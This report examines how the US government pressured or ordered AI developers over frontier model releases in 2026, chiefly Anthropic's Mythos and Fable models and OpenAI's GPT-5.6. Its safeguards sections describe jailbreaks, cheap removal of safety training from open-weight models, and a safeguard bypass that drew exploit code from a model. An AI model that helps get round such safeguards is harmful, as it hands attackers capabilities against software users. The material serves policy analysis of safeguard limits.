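# Government directions to private AI developers over the release of frontier models, and whether they must be published

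## Frontier AI models and who decides on their release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. It stops being a frontier model once enough better ones arrive. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold a clear lead. It also counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the builders of frontier models, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

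The company that trains a model, its developer, ordinarily decides whether to release it, when, in what form and to whom. No US federal statute requires the developer to ask permission first, but in 2026 the US government began to intervene in these decisions. How much an intervention can achieve depends partly on what the developer controls. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

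### Forms of release

Irene Solaiman, then at the AI company Hugging Face, described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Four forms of access cover the cases relevant to this report.

The most closed option is internal use, in which only the developer's staff run the model. Even this can carry risk. Before Anthropic let its employees widely use an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, it held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

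Access for trusted partners comes next. These organisations may use a model before the general public does, or instead of it. Several developers released models this way in spring 2026. R&D World (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners and restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, over fears about biological weapons.

In a public release, anyone can use the model through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Users receive the model's answers but have no access to its weights.

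In the most open form of release, the developer publishes the model's weights for download, and people can copy them, run them on their own machines and alter them as they like. Google released Gemma 4, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek released V4 this way within about three weeks in April 2026.

A developer can move through these forms in sequence. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a staged approach in which the developer first offers access through an API, watches for dangerous features, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. The order matters because nobody can undo the publication of the weights.

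A developer can update a model, restrict who uses it or switch it off as long as the weights stay on its own computers or those of a cloud company working for it. Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was removing two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later switched them back on. Once a model's weights are published, an order to the developer has no effect on the copies that other people hold in many countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share, because the risks spread across borders and cannot be reversed.

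Even with a hosted model, withdrawal stops only future access, so a late withdrawal achieves less than an early one. A user who has already found a hole in a bank's software with the model's help will still know about it after the model is switched off. A rival can also copy the model's capabilities through distillation, which means collecting its outputs in bulk and training another model on them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that it had identified large-scale attempts to do this to its Claude models.

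### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to keep a model from helping with serious harm. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or add protections outside the model. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and found that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days so its staff can look for attacks the classifiers missed.

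Safeguards also let a developer release one model in two forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. The public got Fable, with all the safeguards on, while a small group of security organisations got Mythos, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, such as disguising a forbidden request as an innocent one. A narrow jailbreak extracts some help in particular circumstances, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable's safeguards for rewards and found no universal jailbreak, though the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. So it aims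 to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to quickly catch the people who use them.

If nearly every model can be jailbroken, the existence of a jailbreak doesn't settle whether a model is safe to release. The decision depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do, how hard it is to find and what else the attacker could use. A developer and a government can look at the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model.

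Safeguards are harder to enforce once a model's weights can be downloaded, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without its classifier. Refusal training is built into the weights, but it is often easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites experiments in which one team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, for under $200 of computing, and another did something similar with about a hundred training examples. Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through a service that let customers train it further, but a developer can shut down such a service.

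Developers are working on weights that resist tampering. OpenAI reported that its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its threshold for high-risk capability even after it retrained them for harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions this result and cautions that evaluators still struggle to measure how well such defences would withstand real attackers.

### Why software flaws made release a security question

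Almost all software contains flaws, some of which let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of abusing a flaw. Finding zero-days and writing exploits used to take rare expertise, which gave everybody some protection.

Mythos Preview weakened this protection. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the model at Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability, and let it work alone. The model read the code, formed guesses, ran the program to check them and wrote up what it found. It discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that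 let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total.

Mythos Preview improved most over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. Both models were given flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

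These are a developer's findings about its own product, and most of the flaws remained secret because nobody had fixed them yet. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, partly confirmed the findings. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended target. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems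 on its own once someone had given it access to the network.

The skill is hard to confine to good uses, because finding a security hole takes much the same work whether the aim is to patch it or exploit it. Anthropic did not set out to train this skill. According to Carlini and colleagues, it emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer cannot easily leave it out of a stronger model.

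A developer can choose who gets the skill first. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. If everyone had received the model that day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while defenders were still patching them. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short run if developers release them carelessly. On this view, changing a release date by a few months affects national security.

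### A developer deciding for itself

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work, for which Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

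No statute required Anthropic to withhold the model, and neither did the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on handling dangerous capabilities. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from that policy. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. It discussed the model's abilities with US officials and gave government organisations access for testing, but it made the decision itself.

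Anthropic also decided for itself to change course. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, reported that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). One week later it released Fable 5 to the public and said its new safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in under three months. The safeguards may well have been ready, and the outside testing gives some reason to think so, but the company that made that judgment also stood to earn money from the release.

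By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, but the developers still define the thresholds.

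### The US bodies involved

Two bodies in the US Commerce Department have very different powers over AI. One is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. These rules require a company to obtain a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, and they can also treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. When the department applied the rules to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, they became a means of deciding when an American company may launch a product, which Congress and the bureau had not designed them to do.

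The other body tests AI models, and it has had three names. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported, and most documents from the first part of 2026 use that name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, and its official NIST page gives its current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

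CAISI tests models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see everything a model can do. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, so all five major American developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

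None of the tasks on NIST's list gives the centre authority to approve or block a release. The centre has no permanent basis in statute, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and was informally reporting to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The department's technical expertise is therefore in a body that cannot give orders, while the bureau that holds its legal powers has rules meant for another purpose.

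By default, the developer decides whether to release a frontier model. The first question is who, if anyone, may overrule that decision, on what grounds and through what procedure. The second is whether the public must be told when that happens. Withdrawing a popular model is hard to hide because millions of users notice. But an order given before launch may leave no public trace, since outsiders can't tell whether the government has forbidden a model or the developer hasn't finished it.

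## What counts as a government direction

A direction is a binding order from the executive branch to a named body about how to act in a particular case. In a direction about an AI model's release, officials tell one developer whether, when or to whom it may release the model. American officials influenced several releases in 2026, often through phone calls, private objections and voluntary frameworks, and people disagreed about whether these amounted to orders. Five features help classify such cases: a named addressee, a specific act, a legal basis, a penalty and a duration.

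An order to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 has a named addressee, but a ban on all models that can write exploits does not, even if only one company has such a model at the time.

To count as a direction, an instruction must be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer has complied. Telling a developer to withdraw a model by Friday or to limit access to 20 companies meets this test, but telling it to release the model responsibly does not, because the developer wouldn't know what it had to do.

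The legal basis is the power officials claim when they give the order, usually under a statute. The order counts as a direction even if a court later finds that they lacked that power and strikes it down, because until then the developer had to obey or risk punishment.

The penalty is whatever the law lets the government do to a developer that disobeys, such as fining it or prosecuting its managers. The letter to the developer need not mention a penalty if the statute authorizing it provides one.

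A direction can run for a fixed period, until the developer meets a condition, or until officials lift it. It does not need a stated duration, because an order without an end date still binds the developer. Duration matters commercially, though, because better models arrive within months and an open-ended suspension could last for most of the time in which a model is worth selling.

### Instruments that resemble directions

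| Instrument | Who issues it | Who must follow it | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A minister or agency | One named developer | A legal penalty |
| General rule | A legislature or regulator | Every developer that fits a description | A legal penalty |
| Licensing | A legislature sets it up and an authority decides each application | Every developer with a model of the covered kind | A penalty for releasing without approval |
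| Court order | A judge | The parties to a case | Punishment for contempt of court |
| Contract term | The government and the developer, by agreement | The developer that signed | Damages or the loss of the contract |
| Request | Any official | Nobody | No legal penalty, though officials may retaliate in other ways |

Unlike a general rule, which treats competitors alike, a direction can stop one company from selling a product while its rivals go on selling an equivalent one. California's SB 53 is a general rule because it requires every large developer to publish a safety policy. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the Trump administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of company-specific interventions, made outside formal rulemaking and with few published standards.

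Licensing and directions differ most when officials do nothing. Under licensing, a model stays off the market until an authority approves it, so a slow or understaffed agency delays every launch. If officials can only issue directions, the developer can release the model unless they intervene, so a slow agency may let a dangerous model through. Officials can also combine the two by telling a single company that it now needs a licence, which is how the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

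Like a direction, a court order names its addressee and carries a penalty, but it comes from a judge who is independent of the executive and normally hears both sides first.

The government acts as a customer when it sets contract terms. A national security memorandum of early June 2026 lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A developer that loses such a contract can still sell its model to everyone else. Developers' testing agreements with the Commerce Department are also voluntary.

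### Withholding a model and giving access to it

Officials might direct a developer to withhold a model or to give others access to it. An order to withhold can delay a launch, limit it to certain users or stop it. An order to give access can require letting a ministry or an allied government use the model or, in the extreme case, publishing its weights.

The US government has pressed Anthropic both to widen access to its models and to limit it. The Pentagon wanted access for purposes that included domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused, and the government classified the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. In spring 2026 the White House objected to Anthropic giving another model to more companies.

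Orders to withhold a model and orders to provide access to it need separate justifications. A developer can obey an order to withhold by doing nothing, and officials can reverse it later by allowing the release. An access order may require the developer to supply staff and computing power, and perhaps to serve a use it considers wrong. If the order covers the weights, nobody can reverse it. A legislature could reasonably grant one power and refuse the other.

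Some interventions both grant and deny access to a model. When officials choose the trusted partners for a restricted release, they also exclude every other organisation, including the partners' competitors.

### The objection to wider access to Mythos

In late April 2026, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Members of the administration told the company that they disagreed with the plan, according to an anonymous administration official cited by Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

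The White House cited security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But an Anthropic spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more parties, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

This intervention was addressed to a named company, Anthropic, and concerned a specific act, but the reports mention no legal basis, penalty or end date. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the White House had "ordered" Anthropic not to expand access, but he doubted that the White House had any legal say in the matter and could not tell what would have happened if Anthropic had gone ahead. On the public evidence, officials made a request and Anthropic complied.

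Anthropic had reasons to comply that had little to do with the merits of the objection. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted that the company and the administration had only recently begun to mend relations after the military dispute. Within five weeks of these reports, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, twice as many as officials had opposed. Officials may have changed their minds, or Anthropic may have changed its terms, but because the objection was private, outsiders have little evidence of what happened.

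The missing legal basis also made the government's motives harder to judge. Mowshowitz pointed out that the European Union was pressing Anthropic to give important European firms access, and he wondered whether the White House was worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans. A statute that grants a power usually limits the purposes for which officials may use it. If officials had cited a statute, Anthropic could have checked their reasons against those limits.

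### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so officials had to act on this one.

In section 3, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They were to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would designate a model a "covered frontier model".

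The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating developers can ask the government whether an unfinished model meets the designation. If it does, they can let officials use it first, for at most 30 days, before any other trusted partner receives it. Developers and officials choose those partners together. The White House later decided not to publish the evaluation framework, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

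The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer could follow the framework and still keep its model from the public indefinitely. An earlier draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

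Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press found that both the May draft and the final order ruled this out.

The clause stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but they can still use powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 of the order preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Section 5 also says the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials asked for 60 days instead of 30.

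Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing through the order, because he would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and he invoked none. If that is right, section 3(c) disclaims a power that the order could not have conferred.

The order is neither a direction to a developer nor a licensing scheme, because it requires nothing of developers and sets no penalty for staying out. It does give officials a regular occasion to discuss a named model with its developer before launch and to make requests about it. According to Just Security, large developers also have a commercial reason to join, because they can help write the rules for early access and strengthen their own position in the market.

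### The accord of September 2026

Trump again chose a voluntary arrangement when he and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. NDTV Profit set out its terms in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

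Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies committed to. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

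According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would join a committee to oversee it. They also noted that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and NDTV Profit noted that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

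Although the accord names its parties, it falls well short of a direction, because the companies made promises about their internal organisation and took on no duty to hold back a particular model. The signatories left open turning the four steps into law, but such a law would be a general rule for all large developers.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported that, one day before the signing, OpenAI announced it was holding back its model Astra 6.1 because internal tests found it did not meet safety standards. OpenAI presented this as its own decision, but it had attributed the delay of GPT-5.6 three months earlier to the government. To a customer waiting for the model, the two delays would have looked much the same.

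### The request about GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked the company to limit the release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The objection over Mythos came after Anthropic's first partners had received the model.

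Reports differ on what OpenAI had planned. Politico reported that the company had not intended to restrict access until the White House asked, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the number to around 20.

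On Wednesday 24 June, Altman spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. One source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, went further, saying that OpenAI had already shared its plans for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick warned it not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. The next day, Altman wrote to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information.

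The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request. It objected to this becoming the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, but said it had agreed because this was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, a milder description than the one in Altman's memo. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI also explained that it supplied names and officials gave feedback.

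During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch that night. A White House official rejected the "green light" description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The launch took place on 9 July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), thirteen days after the preview began.

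After the launch, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One person said future restricted releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official again denied giving approvals.

Officials named a developer and asked for a specific act, and both sides expected the restriction to last for weeks. But no report mentions a statute or a penalty, so by the five features this was a request. Critics thought it was more than that. Roytburg and Nolan quoted Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who had previously described the government's approach as "a backdoor licensing regime". They also quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who complained of informal licensing without consistent rules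 or public transparency.

### When a request amounts to a direction

A developer may agree to a request because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. If a law regulates only formal directions, officials can avoid its limits by asking informally, such as by phone. US courts have dealt with a similar problem in First Amendment cases. The amendment forbids the government to suppress speech, and officials sometimes try to get around it by pressuring a private company to suppress speech for them.

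The leading case is *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth blacklisted publications and notified a distributor about them. The commission could not punish anyone, and the distributor would have broken no law by ignoring it. The Supreme Court nevertheless found that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution (reprinted in *American Constitutionalism*, Oxford University Press).

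Officials may still try to persuade. They may also consult with a company to help it obey the law, provided the consultation is genuine, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. Lower courts often use four factors to separate persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive, according to The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*.

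The Supreme Court applied these ideas in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had told executives at Lloyd's of London her agency would be less interested in the company's unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed and cut its ties with the NRA.

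The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test was whether Vullo's conduct, viewed in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency could meet this test as well as an open threat. The justices did not find that Vullo had coerced anyone, because courts assume at this early stage of a case that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The appeals court dismissed the suit again in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

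In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court made such claims harder to bring. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and the harm they feared. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgment. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

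*Murthy* would matter less if OpenAI sued, since it could testify about why it had limited its release. A business left out of the preview would have to show that OpenAI had excluded it because of the government.

These precedents apply imperfectly to AI because a First Amendment claim would require a court to treat the release of a model as speech and to find that officials meant to suppress it, whereas the stated concern about GPT-5.6 was security. But their test for a threat is useful even if releasing a model is not speech. A request is in practice a direction if a reasonable developer would understand that officials are likely to use their power against it if it refuses.

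The argument that OpenAI faced such a threat begins with Lutnick's authority. Twelve days before he spoke to Altman, his department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from all its customers. Axios reported that Lutnick's signature was on the letter imposing the controls. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman therefore had a recent example of what could happen to a company with a comparable model, and Lutnick didn't need to state the threat. If The Decoder's account is accurate, he also phrased his message as a warning. OpenAI then accepted terms that it publicly disliked. It explained that this was the strongest path to a wider release, which makes most sense if the company thought an immediate wide release might provoke the government.

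There is also a serious argument that OpenAI chose freely. No report describes a threat to use export controls or any other sanction against it. The company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and it described its cooperation as voluntary. It also had safety reasons for going slowly, and its announcement said the release was phased partly because benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. Even without coercion, a developer might well accept a two-week delay to keep a good relationship with the government or to have a say in the permanent framework, and companies often make such bargains.

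The evidence favours coercion, though not overwhelmingly. Officials had to approve each customer, which OpenAI had not expected and did not want. The company's own caution could explain a phased release but not this requirement, so on customer approval the request probably worked as a direction. The phone call is the weakest part of the case, because the public has only two second-hand accounts of what Lutnick said, and they differ in tone.

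The White House's statement that companies need no permission does little to settle whether OpenAI was given a direction. Rhode Island's distributor could also have refused without breaking the law. The statement would have mattered more in June, especially if officials had added that the Commerce Department would take no action against OpenAI for declining. When it came in July, OpenAI had already accepted the restrictions and was preparing its public launch.

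## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

Anthropic received an order with all five features of a direction two weeks before OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. He cited legal powers, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and imposed the requirement "until further notice", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* by Bloomberg, whose reporters saw a copy of the letter.

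### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable to the public and Mythos to a small group of security partners. Government testers had examined Fable before the launch. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved the model's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). People close to the matter said Commerce Department agencies had tested and approved it, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier, did not require approval.

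Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that Fable and Mythos could be jailbroken, Axios reported. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Jassy was worried about frontier models in general and had not singled out Anthropic's.

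Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, and the two sides disagree about what happened. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official complained that the company had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. According to some accounts, the 90-minute deadline was in the letter, but Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately.

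The letter arrived early on Friday evening, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### Why a rule about foreign persons worked as a recall

Lutnick required a licence to export the models to any destination or to transfer them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. In export law, "foreign person" covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa would be a foreign person.

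Anthropic could not reliably identify such users in real time. Keeping the models running for everyone while it built a nationality check would have risked prosecution, so it switched them off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

Checking users at login would not have been enough either, because many requests reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that foreign employees might be using the models indirectly through internal tools or automated agents. During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) presumes it did so to comply with the order.

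The order also cut off people whom the US government had reason to want as users. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, following weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

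### The partial exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington, and its staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. He said Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex named more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

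Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because officials knew who would use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that testers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the testers thought that of the old safeguards too, the department's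 own experts gave little support to the claim that Fable had been unsafe to release.

In the 30 June letter, which Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times viewed, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic gave more detail on its website. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give officials expanded access before a broad release, and to provide staff and computing power to help them test the models and their safeguards.

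Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider, and possibly to require a licence again, "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), objected that he gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented a customer that sued over the order, but the wording supports its objection. "Circumstances" could mean almost anything, and Anthropic can't easily show that it has kept a promise to work with the government on standards that do not yet exist.

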